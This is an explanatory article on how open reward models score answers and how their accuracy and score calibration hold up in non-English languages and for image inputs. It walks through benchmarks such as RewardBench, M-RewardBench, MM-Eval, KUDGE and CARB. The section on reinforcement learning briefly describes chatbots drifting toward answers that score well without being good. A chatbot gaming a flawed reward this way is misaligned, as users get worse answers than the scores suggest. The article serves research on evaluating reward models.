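# Open reward models for non-English and vision-language inputs

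## What does a reward model do, and what changes when the input is not English text?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another AI system's answers in place of a human rater. Given a prompt and an answer, it estimates how good the answer is; given two answers, it can pick the better one. Developers need reward models because nobody has a formula for a good answer, and people cannot read every answer a chatbot produces during training. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons between answers and can then score answers that no person has rated.

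Most downloadable reward models were trained on English text, and most published tests of them also use English text. Chatbots, however, answer questions in many languages, and many now accept photographs, charts and screenshots alongside text. A reward model that ranks two English answers correctly may not do so for two Hindi answers, or for two descriptions of a photograph.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

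Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers ask human annotators which answer is better, or ask a strong language model, which costs less. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods and several mixtures of them. Annotators sometimes also mark how much better the chosen answer is, but most developers discard that information.

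To turn pairs into a training signal, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Write r(answer) for the score that the model gives an answer. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer at

P = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a gap of zero between the scores gives a probability of one half. Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of

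loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen answer is "Canberra" and the rejected answer is "Sydney". If the model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, the probability is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to widen the gap in favour of the chosen answer. The strength of this adjustment equals one minus the probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so pairs that the model has in the wrong order change the weights most.

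The loss does not depend on the absolute level of the scores. As Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so 101.5 and 100.5 would serve as well as 1.5 and 0.5. Training also compares only answers to the same prompt, so a score of 1.5 on an English prompt need not mean the same as 1.5 on a Swahili one.

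### Scalar models, judges, critics and implicit rewards

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. Its last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer in a trained language model with a linear layer that has a single output, and apply the new layer to the hidden state at the last token of the answer. The output is a single number, called a pointwise score because the model computes it for each answer without using competing answers as input. Some papers call these models classifiers or discriminative reward models.

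A judge keeps the word-prediction layer and gives its verdict in text. The developer supplies instructions, the prompt and the answers. In a widely copied template from the chatbot test MT-Bench, the model compares two answers, explains itself briefly and finishes with a code for A, B or a tie. The template also includes an instruction not to favour the longer answer or the one that comes first. Other templates ask for a rating of a single answer. The explanation is optional. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares models that output only the letter A or B with models that reason first. Developers can also use the probability that a judge assigns to the letter A as a score, which makes the judge somewhat like a scalar model.

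Any capable language model can act as a judge when prompted. A critic is a judge trained specifically for evaluation, so that it outputs a verdict and its reasons, such as a score of 2 out of 5 and a sentence naming the factual error. Prometheus 2 is an open, text-only critic, and LLaVA-Critic evaluates answers about images.

An implicit reward model began life as something else. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model. The result still contains a reward, which one can compute by comparing the trained model with the reference model it started from:

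r(answer) = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here β is a constant from the training set-up. The last term cancels when the two answers share a prompt. If DPO quadrupled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, then with β = 0.1 their rewards would be about 0.14 and −0.07, leaving out the shared term. The first answer has the higher reward even if it is still the less probable of the two.

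### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot being trained writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds, the chatbot can drift towards answers that score well without being good, so an error in the reward model can grow into a persistent flaw in the chatbot's answers.

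In best-of-n selection, a chatbot produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This changes no weights. If n is 16, the reward model has to rank the best answer first, but the order of the other 15 doesn't matter.

Developers also use reward models to filter data. They sample several answers to each prompt, then either train on the top-scoring ones or pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one as new preference data. Ranking answers to the same prompt requires only the differences between their scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss trains. Keeping every answer above a fixed score is riskier because it assumes that scores are comparable across prompts.

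### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench

Reward models are usually evaluated by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. A scalar model is correct on a pair when r(chosen) exceeds r(rejected), an implicit reward model when the log ratio is higher for the chosen answer, and a judge when its verdict favors the chosen answer.

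*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at the Allen Institute for AI, made this measure standard. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, divided into four sections. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of ArmoRM, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters that led the ranking in the 2024 paper.

| Section | Pairs | How the two answers differ | ArmoRM |
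|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Thorough answer against a clearly weaker one | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Close calls, and polished answers to a slightly different question | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal against harmful text; for harmless prompts that sound dangerous, a helpful answer against a refusal | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematics or code against a version with an error | 97.3% |

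The 2024 paper calculated the overall score by averaging these sections with a fifth set of older test data at half weight. ArmoRM scored 89.0, just ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used as a judge (88.1, without the older data). The best open judge, Llama 3 70B, scored 75.4.

In Chat Hard, the most instructive section, some rejected answers respond fluently to a related question instead of the one in the prompt. On one subset of these, Starling-RM-34B picked the right answer only 31.3% of the time, well below chance, although it scored 96.9% on ordinary chat. It had apparently learned to judge how well an answer was written more than whether it addressed the question. Length does not easily explain the result, because the chosen answers were designed to be similar in length to the rejected ones, or shorter.

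Implicit reward models have a different weakness, which is that they depend on having the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues scored the DPO-trained Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct without its reference model, its average fell from 82.2 to 64.2, and DPO models paired with a wrong reference model scored roughly at chance.

RewardBench's creators acknowledged three limits. They assembled most pairs semi-automatically instead of collecting human preferences, formatting may reveal some of the labels, and in 2024 they did not yet know whether a high score predicted usefulness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last limit with a harder test, in which the model must usually find one correct answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated strongly (0.87)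 with the quality of the answers that each one picked out of 16. The score predicted reinforcement learning results less well. In 17 PPO runs, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots, and results dropped sharply when the reward model and the chatbot were built from different base models. Pairwise accuracy is therefore decent evidence of how well a reward model will do at best-of-n selection, but weaker evidence of how well it will work in training.

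The original RewardBench remains the reference point for work outside English text. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja et al., 2024) translated it into 23 languages, and image benchmarks have adopted its format of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

### How a reward model takes in an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides the typical design into a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. The projector converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the format the language model uses for words, often after merging neighbouring lists to save computation. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma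 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all, and reduces them to 256 visual tokens by averaging. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a small neural network to merge the lists from each two-by-two block of patches into one token. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question.

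A vision-language model is turned into a scalar reward model in the same way as a text model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, replaced the word-prediction layer of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with a layer that computes one score from the hidden state after the answer's last token. They kept the vision encoder fixed and trained the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss. The only change in the formula is that the score depends on an image as well as a question and an answer. Judges and critics need no new layer, because a vision-language model can already write a verdict.

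Some reward models score generated video (*SoliReward*, 2025) or assess whether a robot has completed its task (*World-Env*, 2025). These models often share this architecture but are used for a different purpose.

### What an "open" release includes

Developers call a reward model open when at least its weights are available for download, so anyone can run and test it. A fuller release adds the preference data, the code for training or evaluation, and a licence that states what others may do with each part. RewardBench, for example, has its data under the ODC-BY licence and its code under Apache 2.0. Wang and colleagues published the weights of Skywork-VL Reward, but about 50,000 of the human comparisons behind it are proprietary, so outsiders can measure the model's accuracy but cannot retrain it or search all of its training data for the cause of an error.

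Using an implicit reward model requires both the chatbot's weights and the reference model's, because the reward is based on the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to a response. Some DPO releases do not clearly document which reference model they used. Missing data is a particular obstacle outside English. *CAPO* (2025), a study of preference training across languages, reports that none of the multilingual preference datasets in four earlier papers had become public.

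### Why scores may fail outside English text

Gureja and colleagues observe that developers train and evaluate reward models mainly in English. *M-Prometheus* (2025) reports, for example, that the training sets of Prometheus 2 are English text generated by GPT-4. Some datasets include other languages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open collection of human comparisons with a multilingual portion, and *mR3* (2025) draws on a public set of 140,000 votes from the website Chatbot Arena that covers 126 languages. But 52% of those votes concern English conversations, and Polish, Russian and Chinese account for another 22%, which leaves an average of about 300 votes for each of the other 122 languages.

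What a reward model learns from English preferences could still carry over to other languages, because the underlying language model was usually trained on text in many languages and may represent a factual error in Turkish much as it does one in English. But the reward model may also learn to favor surface features such as length and formatting. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a reward model trained on the English portion depended substantially more on answer length than one trained on the multilingual portion, and slightly more on formatting. A preference for a certain length or layout may work for English answers but give misleading scores in languages with different writing conventions or a different number of tokens per sentence.

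Images raise a separate problem, because a reward model can learn to pick the better answer from its wording alone. For example, two answers might describe a photograph of a street as "A red bus at a stop" and "A red bus at a stop, with three smiling passengers waving from the window." If the photograph shows no passengers, the second answer is wrong, but you can confirm that only by looking at the image. The wording still gives a hint, because invented detail of this kind is common in rejected answers. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the chosen answer scores higher, whether the model checked the picture or guessed from the phrasing. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three image datasets with all the images removed. On held-out pairs from the same datasets, these models still preferred the chosen answer at least 85% of the time.

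## How much accuracy do reward models lose outside English?

In the first broad test, from 2024, judges lost about 3 points of pairwise accuracy on average when the same pairs appeared in other languages, while scalar and implicit reward models lost more than 8. Strong judges from 2025 lose roughly 1 to 4 points on that test. But all these figures come from machine-translated English pairs, and benchmarks that use material from other languages give less consistent results.

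### How M-RewardBench works

Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench by running the English pairs of RewardBench through the Google Translate API. Reviewers checked the output, and the team dropped prompts that contained several translation errors or depended on English, such as a request for two rhymes for "moon" and a request to correct an English sentence. They also dropped some coding questions, such as those about Excel functions, because they machine translated poorly. This left 2,869 of the original 2,985 pairs in each of 23 languages. Nearly all of the 116 dropped pairs came from the Chat and Chat Hard categories.

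The count of 23 apparently includes Chinese twice, in simplified and traditional characters, since the paper's tables list only 22 language codes. The paper classes all these languages as high- or medium-resource, so the benchmark provides no evidence about low-resource languages such as Swahili. The benchmark's main strength is that every language has the same pairs, so if a model scores lower in Turkish than in Dutch, the reason cannot simply be that the Turkish questions were harder.

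The benchmark also includes a new task, in which the model picks the better of two translations. The translations come from MAPLE, a dataset in which human translators rated five translations of each source text from 1 to 6. Easy pairs contain the best and worst translations, and hard pairs contain two of the middle three. There are 100 easy and 100 hard pairs for each direction, covering English to and from German and Chinese.

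### Losses by model type, task and language

All 23 reward models in the full results scored lower on the translated pairs than on the English ones. The largest drop was 6 points among judges and more than 13 among scalar and implicit reward models. English and translated scores correlated strongly (0.92), so models that did better in English usually did better in translation too.

The losses varied widely by task. The table shows the change in accuracy from English to the average of the other languages for six of the ten best models, along with the average change for all ten.

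| Model | Type | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Judge | −0.6 | −6.5 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Judge | −1.8 | −11.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Scalar | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |
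| Average of the top ten | | −6.2 | −5.6 | −6.0 | −2.3 |

The paper's text gives the average loss on Chat Hard as 5.96, but its table lists that figure for Safety. The Chat average is misleading because it combines judges that lost less than 3 points with three models that lost between 10 and 21. Chat contains RewardBench's easy pairs, and a scalar model that fails on them in translation has probably learned to recognise good English answers by features that translation removes. Reasoning scores fell least, perhaps because code and equations look much the same in every language.

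Gureja and colleagues report the highest average accuracy for Portuguese, at 68.7%, and the lowest for Arabic, at 62.8%. The scores in the paper's appendix, averaged over the 23 models, also put Portuguese first, at 70.5%, but they put Persian last, at 64.1%, with Arabic at 66.1%. Persian scores below Arabic for 21 of the 23 models. Both sets of averages show a gap of about six points between the best and worst languages, so the size of the gap is more certain than which language is worst.

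Gureja and colleagues connect these differences to the amount of text available in each language. Accuracy does rise with resources overall, but resources cannot explain all of the variation. Indonesian, which the paper classes as medium-resource, averages 68.6% in the appendix, about four points above Persian and Hindi, which it classes as high-resource. Indonesian's Latin alphabet may help, but with only 22 languages, it is hard to separate the effects of script, language family and training data.

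Accuracy also varied far more by language for some models than for others. GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French, while Tülu 2.5 13B, a scalar reward model, ranged from 56.3% in Hindi to 75.2% in Portuguese. Tülu's average of 66.9% would be a poor estimate of its accuracy in either of those two languages.

Judges lost nearly all of their advantage over scalar models on the translation task. GPT-4o led with 82.5%, but Eurus RM 7B, a scalar model that came eleventh on the main test, placed fourth with 80.0%. Difficulty affected accuracy more than model type did. GPT-4o picked the better English-to-Chinese translation in 98% of easy pairs and 80% of hard ones. On hard English-to-German pairs, it was right only 61% of the time.

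### Cohen's kappa and changed verdicts

Equal accuracy in two languages does not mean that a model gives the same verdicts in both. It may get different pairs wrong. To measure this, Gureja and colleagues compared each model's choices in English with its choices on the same pairs in every other language, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two sets of verdicts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each label appears in each set. A kappa of 1 means the verdicts are identical, and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance.

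Suppose a model picks the chosen answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs in English and in 800 of the same 1,000 pairs in Hindi, so its accuracy is 80% in both languages. If 80 of the pairs it got right in English are wrong in Hindi, and 80 that it got wrong are right, it has reversed its preference on 16% of the pairs with no change in accuracy. Observed agreement (p_o) is then 0.84, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

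No model in the study reached a kappa of 1, and the most accurate models were not always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B had a higher average accuracy than Llama 3 70B (76.6% against 71.8%) but changed its verdicts more often between languages. For six judges examined in Indonesian, most disagreements with their English verdicts occurred in Chat, where the better answer is often a matter of taste, and fewer occurred in Safety and Reasoning, which have more objective answers.

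Because of such reversals, a chatbot trained in several languages with one of these reward models could learn to answer the same request differently depending on the language, even if the accuracy scores show no problem.

### Poor translation or poor judging?

If the translator garbles the chosen answer, a reward model that prefers the rejected answer may be right but will still be marked wrong. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from translation errors in the benchmark.

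Gureja and colleagues tested this by translating the pairs a second time with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model that generally produces worse translations than Google's. Ten reward models scored 1 to 3 points higher on the Google version. The team also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to judge a sample of pairs without seeing the labels. The speakers agreed with the original English labels on 80% to 87% of pairs at first, and on 94% to 98% after the team filtered and refined the data. The later figures are less independent because the team discussed most of the disagreements with the speakers before updating the labels. Those disagreements concerned Safety pairs in which a speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal.

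The difference of 1 to 3 points between translators is about as large as the judges' average loss, so better translations might remove much of that loss. But translation errors alone cannot explain why scalar and implicit models lost more than 8 points, because the judges were given the same text and lost only 3. Clumsy phrasing may affect scalar models more, but that would be a weakness in the reward model.

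Nobody has yet measured how much human translation would help. The M-RewardBench paper notes that the benchmark's creators did not run a comparison with human translations. It also contradicts *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), which describes the benchmark as professionally translated by people in every language.

### MM-Eval and tasks specific to a language

A benchmark translated from English leaves out problems that English answers do not have. For instance, a chatbot replying in Korean may slip in Chinese words, a mistake that translations of fluent English answers rarely contain. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) is built around such problems. Its main part has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, although no single task covers all 18. The table compares a judge with a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

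| Task | Pairs | Languages | Chosen answer against rejected answer | GPT-4o | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | Correct against incorrect solution to a maths problem | 82.9% | 74.6% |
| Chat | 444 | 7 | Reply that people ranked higher against one they ranked lower | 73.0% | 63.5% |
| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | Right against wrong answer about rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order | 87.1% | 77.5% |
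| Language hallucination | 1,203 | 7 | Clean answer against a copy with foreign words inserted | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | Refusal against a harmful answer | 37.6% | 81.7% |
| All pairs | 4,981 | 18 | | 69.9% | 76.2% |

The Linguistics task restores some content that M-RewardBench had to remove, such as questions about rhyme. Another subset, covering 122 languages, measures shifts in absolute scores instead of pairwise accuracy.

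The twelve models' total scores average 66.7% (the paper's text gives 68.9%), and the Skywork model scored highest. The ranking of model types is the reverse of the one on M-RewardBench, mostly because of the Safety task, where GPT-4o often preferred the harmful answer. GPT-4o beat the Skywork model on three of the other four tasks. The type of reward model that scores best outside English therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

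A model could earn points on Safety by preferring fluent prose. Google Translate produced the harmful answers, whereas GPT-4o mini wrote the refusals directly, so the refusals are more fluent. Most of the twelve models still scored near or below chance, which Son and colleagues attribute to the adversarial prompts in the source data.

Accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8% lower than in English on Linguistics and 18.4% lower on Safety, but it was higher on Reasoning. This is probably because the wrong maths solutions, which a language model wrote, were persuasive in high-resource languages but often obviously wrong in low-resource ones, making those pairs easier. A benchmark whose answers come from models writing in each language captures more realistic mistakes, but its scores are harder to compare between languages.

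Some evidence suggests that MM-Eval is useful in practice. Son and colleagues used five reward models for best-of-n selection, picking from 32 answers that a small chatbot gave to each of a set of competition maths questions in many languages. A model's rank on MM-Eval predicted how well it selected answers (R² = 0.85, p = 0.03), but its ranks on RewardBench and M-RewardBench had almost no predictive value. Five models and a single maths test are weak evidence for preferring one benchmark over another, particularly since maths is MM-Eval's largest task. Still, the result suggests that a high M-RewardBench score does not guarantee good selection in other languages.

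### Benchmarks written in Korean and Chinese

A benchmark built from material in the target language needs no translation. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces KUDGE, a Korean benchmark based on 90 instructions written by hand, many of them about Korean culture. Fifteen annotators rated answers from 31 language models on a scale of 1 to 5. Each of the 818 preference pairs combines an answer rated above 3 with one rated 2 or lower.

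English-trained reward models did surprisingly well on KUDGE's Korean answer pairs. FsfairX-RM-8B, a scalar model, reached 90.2% accuracy, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (89.1%) and GPT-4o (87.8%) used as judges. Among 20 language models acting as judges, RewardBench scores also predicted KUDGE results better than tests of Korean ability did. These results suggest that much of the ability to compare answers does not depend on the language, at least when one answer is clearly better.

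Among the four scalar models, however, the KUDGE ranking was the reverse of the RewardBench ranking. Skywork-Reward-27B had the highest score on RewardBench (93.8%), which is in English, and the lowest on KUDGE (81.1%), while FsfairX, the best of the four on KUDGE, had the lowest RewardBench score (84.4%). The Korean team suspected that the Skywork training data had overfitted the models to RewardBench, but four models are too few to establish that.

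KUDGE also has a set of exam questions with answers in both Korean and English. On the easier questions, four large judges averaged 6.9 points lower in Korean than in English, while four scalar models averaged only 1.2 points lower. This is the opposite of the pattern on M-RewardBench. Unlike M-RewardBench's answers, KUDGE's were originally Korean and then translated into English, so any damage from translation should lower the English scores and make the Korean loss look smaller for both kinds of model. That does not explain why the judges lost more. The test has fewer than 300 questions and covers only one non-English language, so the result is too weak to overturn M-RewardBench's, but it is evidence against a general rule that judges transfer better.

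The models were worse at detecting factual errors. A Korean annotator inserted false statements into good answers, and three reviewers confirmed the error in 54 of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original over the altered version 68.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 66.7% of the time. The two scalar models tested did worse than guessing. OffsetBias-RM-8B scored 42.6%, and FsfairX, which ranked first on the ordinary pairs, scored 38.9%. When the judges saw only the altered answer, each detected 9 of the 54 errors. The test had no English version, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to Korean. But the results show that a score of 90% on pairs with large differences in quality is weak evidence that a model can detect factual errors.

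Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) collected 2,492 Chinese prompts for *Cheems*, more than half from real users and the rest from existing datasets. Human annotators compared five answers to each prompt, three at a time. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scores 93.8% on RewardBench, agreed with the annotators on about 75% of pairs. The 19-point difference does not measure the loss from English to Chinese, because the two benchmarks have different prompts and answers, and human preferences are harder to predict than the labels in RewardBench. Still, the annotators' preferences were predictable enough for a reward model that Wen and colleagues trained on Chinese preferences to reach 83% to 86%, although it had the advantage of training data that followed the benchmark's annotation method.

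### Scores of models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have closed most of the gap on translated pairs. *mR3* compares many judges on English and multilingual benchmarks, with instructions and reasoning in English. The table shows six of these judges.

| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | Loss | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 80.6% | 77.2% | 3.4 | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0% | 84.5% | 3.5 | 80.1% |
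| Qwen3-14B | 89.7% | 88.5% | 1.3 | 84.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | 1.3 | 85.0% |
| RM-R1-14B | 88.5% | 85.5% | 3.0 | 74.1% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6% | 89.0% | 0.6 | 76.3% |

Qwen3-14B, a downloadable general-purpose model, scores five points higher on M-RewardBench than GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024. Its predecessor of the same size lost nearly three times as much accuracy outside English as Qwen3-14B does. Larger models also seem to lose less, since Qwen3-4B loses more than Qwen3-14B.

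Scalar models have improved as well. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports 88.2% on M-RewardBench for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model trained only on English preferences but built on a multilingual language model. The best scalar model in the 2024 study scored 76.2%. Among recent models used as judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 90.8% but Magistral-Small-2509 only 78.9%. The paper gives no matching English scores, so these figures don't show how much accuracy the models lose outside English. The scalar model is still more accurate in some languages than in others. It scores between 90.2% and 91.3% in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies an average of about 87% in the other languages. The same calculation for Qwen3.6 gives a difference of less than one point between the two groups.

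These gains may look larger than they are. RewardBench has been public since 2024, and a model whose training data resembles it would also improve on M-RewardBench, its translated copy. The MM-Eval scores give some reason for caution, since Nemotron-Multilingual-49B and GPT-OSS-120B are level on M-RewardBench but nearly nine points apart on MM-Eval. On IndoPref, an Indonesian preference benchmark, none of the six judges in the table scores above 73.2%.

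### Preferences that differ between cultures

In M-RewardBench, the better answer in English also counts as the better answer in every other language. This is reasonable for a maths solution but doubtful for advice about a wedding or a quarrel with one's parents. Gureja and colleagues found cases in which native speakers preferred the answer labelled as worse in English, and they acknowledge that the benchmark does not test cultural preferences. The same limit applies to translated image benchmarks such as MM-JudgeBench, from *Lost in Translation* (2026).

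Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark called CARB to fill this gap. Its 8,576 prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, and each prompt is in the language of its culture. As in RewardBench 2, the reward model must pick the one suitable answer out of four. Strong language models wrote the suitable answers using correct background material about the culture, and the unsuitable answers came from models that were deliberately given the wrong material.

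The best judge, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, and the best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 73.0%. The judge scored 71.5% in English and 83.4% in German, but the questions differ between cultures, so these scores do not measure how much accuracy it loses outside English. Both types of reward model did worst in the values domain.

Zhang and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot by reinforcement learning and tested the results on three benchmarks of cultural knowledge and relevance. M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while CARB scores explained more than 60%. The comparison favored CARB, which has more in common with those three benchmarks, and it relied on GPT-4o to grade the open-ended answers. CARB also contains some translated text, because GPT-4o translated its questions about values from an English version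 of the World Values Survey. Even so, a developer choosing a reward model for Thai or Arabic users would learn very little from M-RewardBench about how well the resulting chatbot will handle Thai or Arab culture.

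## Do reward scores mean the same thing in every language?

Reward scores usually don't mean the same thing in every language. A reward model may score an answer higher in Hindi than in English even when the two versions have the same meaning. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, because it depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher. The difference becomes visible when a developer applies one cut-off score to all languages, and it may also distort training when a chatbot can choose which language to answer in.

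### Why pairwise accuracy misses a shift

Suppose a reward model scores three preference pairs in English and then scores their Hindi translations, and every Hindi score is 0.8 higher.

| Pair | English, chosen | English, rejected | Hindi, chosen | Hindi, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The model gets the first two pairs right and the third wrong in both languages, so its accuracy is 67% in each. But if a developer keeps every answer that scores above 1, two English answers pass, both of them chosen, while four Hindi answers pass, including two rejected ones.

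The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores. When both answers are in Hindi, the 0.8 shift cancels out of that difference, so training on pairs whose answers share a language does not remove the shift.

### Scores for the same answers in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, by four researchers at Cambridge, looks for such shifts in real reward models. The team took 400 answers from RewardBench and used the same answers in 23 languages, with translations from M-RewardBench. Four scalar models scored them, and four judges rated them from 1 to 5. The judges' instructions were in the same language as the answers, so differences between the translated instructions could explain part of the judges' shift. The scalar models received no instructions.

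The judges' average rating ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. Among the scalar models, Greek had the highest average and English the lowest. These models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was −0.81 between a language's average score and its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive. The pattern was weaker among the judges. M-RewardBench includes no low-resource languages, so "less text" is relative here.

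The pattern also differs between models. In the paper's per-task averages, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored Korean highest, while BTRM Qwen 2 7B scored Chinese even lower than English, so a correction measured on one reward model may not suit another.

### Acceptance rates under a single threshold

The Cambridge team next set one threshold for each model and task at the median score and measured the share of answers in each language that scored above it. For the scalar models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest shares averaged 33 percentage points and reached 43 points on Chat Hard. Even among results with pairwise accuracy above 95%, the share differed by up to 34 points between languages.

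On Safety, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had a pairwise accuracy of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it scored 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones above the acceptance threshold. For the prompt "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the chosen answer challenges the premise and the rejected answer agrees with it. The model ranked the chosen answer higher in both languages, but it gave the rejected answer −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

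This analysis uses only the scores of rejected answers, which the team chose because those scores are more spread out. The 67% is therefore the share of worse answers that passed, not the share of harmful text that passed, because some rejected answers are needless refusals.

Using only rejected answers also makes it hard to tell whether a model scores every Hindi answer higher by a constant amount or is worse at telling good answers from bad ones in Hindi. A constant shift would raise the scores of both, whereas weaker discrimination would probably raise the scores of bad answers and lower those of good ones. The spread of scores gives some support to weaker discrimination, since it was widest in English and among the narrowest in Hindi, Persian and Turkish.

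Weaker judgement might also explain why other studies suggest the opposite. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier papers as evidence that judges give lower scores in low-resource languages. In one of them, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), judges rated only correct reference answers. If judges separate good answers from bad less clearly in unfamiliar languages, they would give good answers lower scores and bad answers higher ones. Testing this would require scores for both kinds of answer in the same languages.

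### Results for newer judges

The Cambridge team repeated the test with two judges released in 2025. The correlation column again compares average ratings with each language's share of Common Crawl.

| Judge | Task | Highest minus lowest average rating | Correlation | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Chat Hard | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 points |
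| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | Chat Hard | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 points |

Hindi and Hebrew were among the three most generously rated languages in all four tests, and English was among the three most strictly rated. Qwen3-32B had larger gaps than GPT-4.1 mini on both tasks, even though it reasoned before giving its verdict.

### Model uncertainty as a possible cause

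The researchers suspected that reward models inflate scores when they are uncertain what a good answer looks like in a language. To measure uncertainty, they took the language model underlying each scalar reward model and calculated how improbable it found each answer:

surprise = −Σ log P(token | instruction and preceding tokens).

Languages with higher average surprise also had higher average scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.81 for the four scalar models together, but ranged from only 0.35 to 0.67 for the models separately.

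This measure is a sum over tokens, and language models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens. For the Llama model underlying URM, total surprise was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but surprise per token was almost the same (34.0 against 33.5), so the total works much like a token count. The team argues that the total is still the right measure, because the translations have the same content and dividing by the token count hides real difficulty. But the correlation cannot show whether uncertainty or token count is responsible. The per-token values also look too high. Random guessing among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would give about 12, so the calculation may contain an error.

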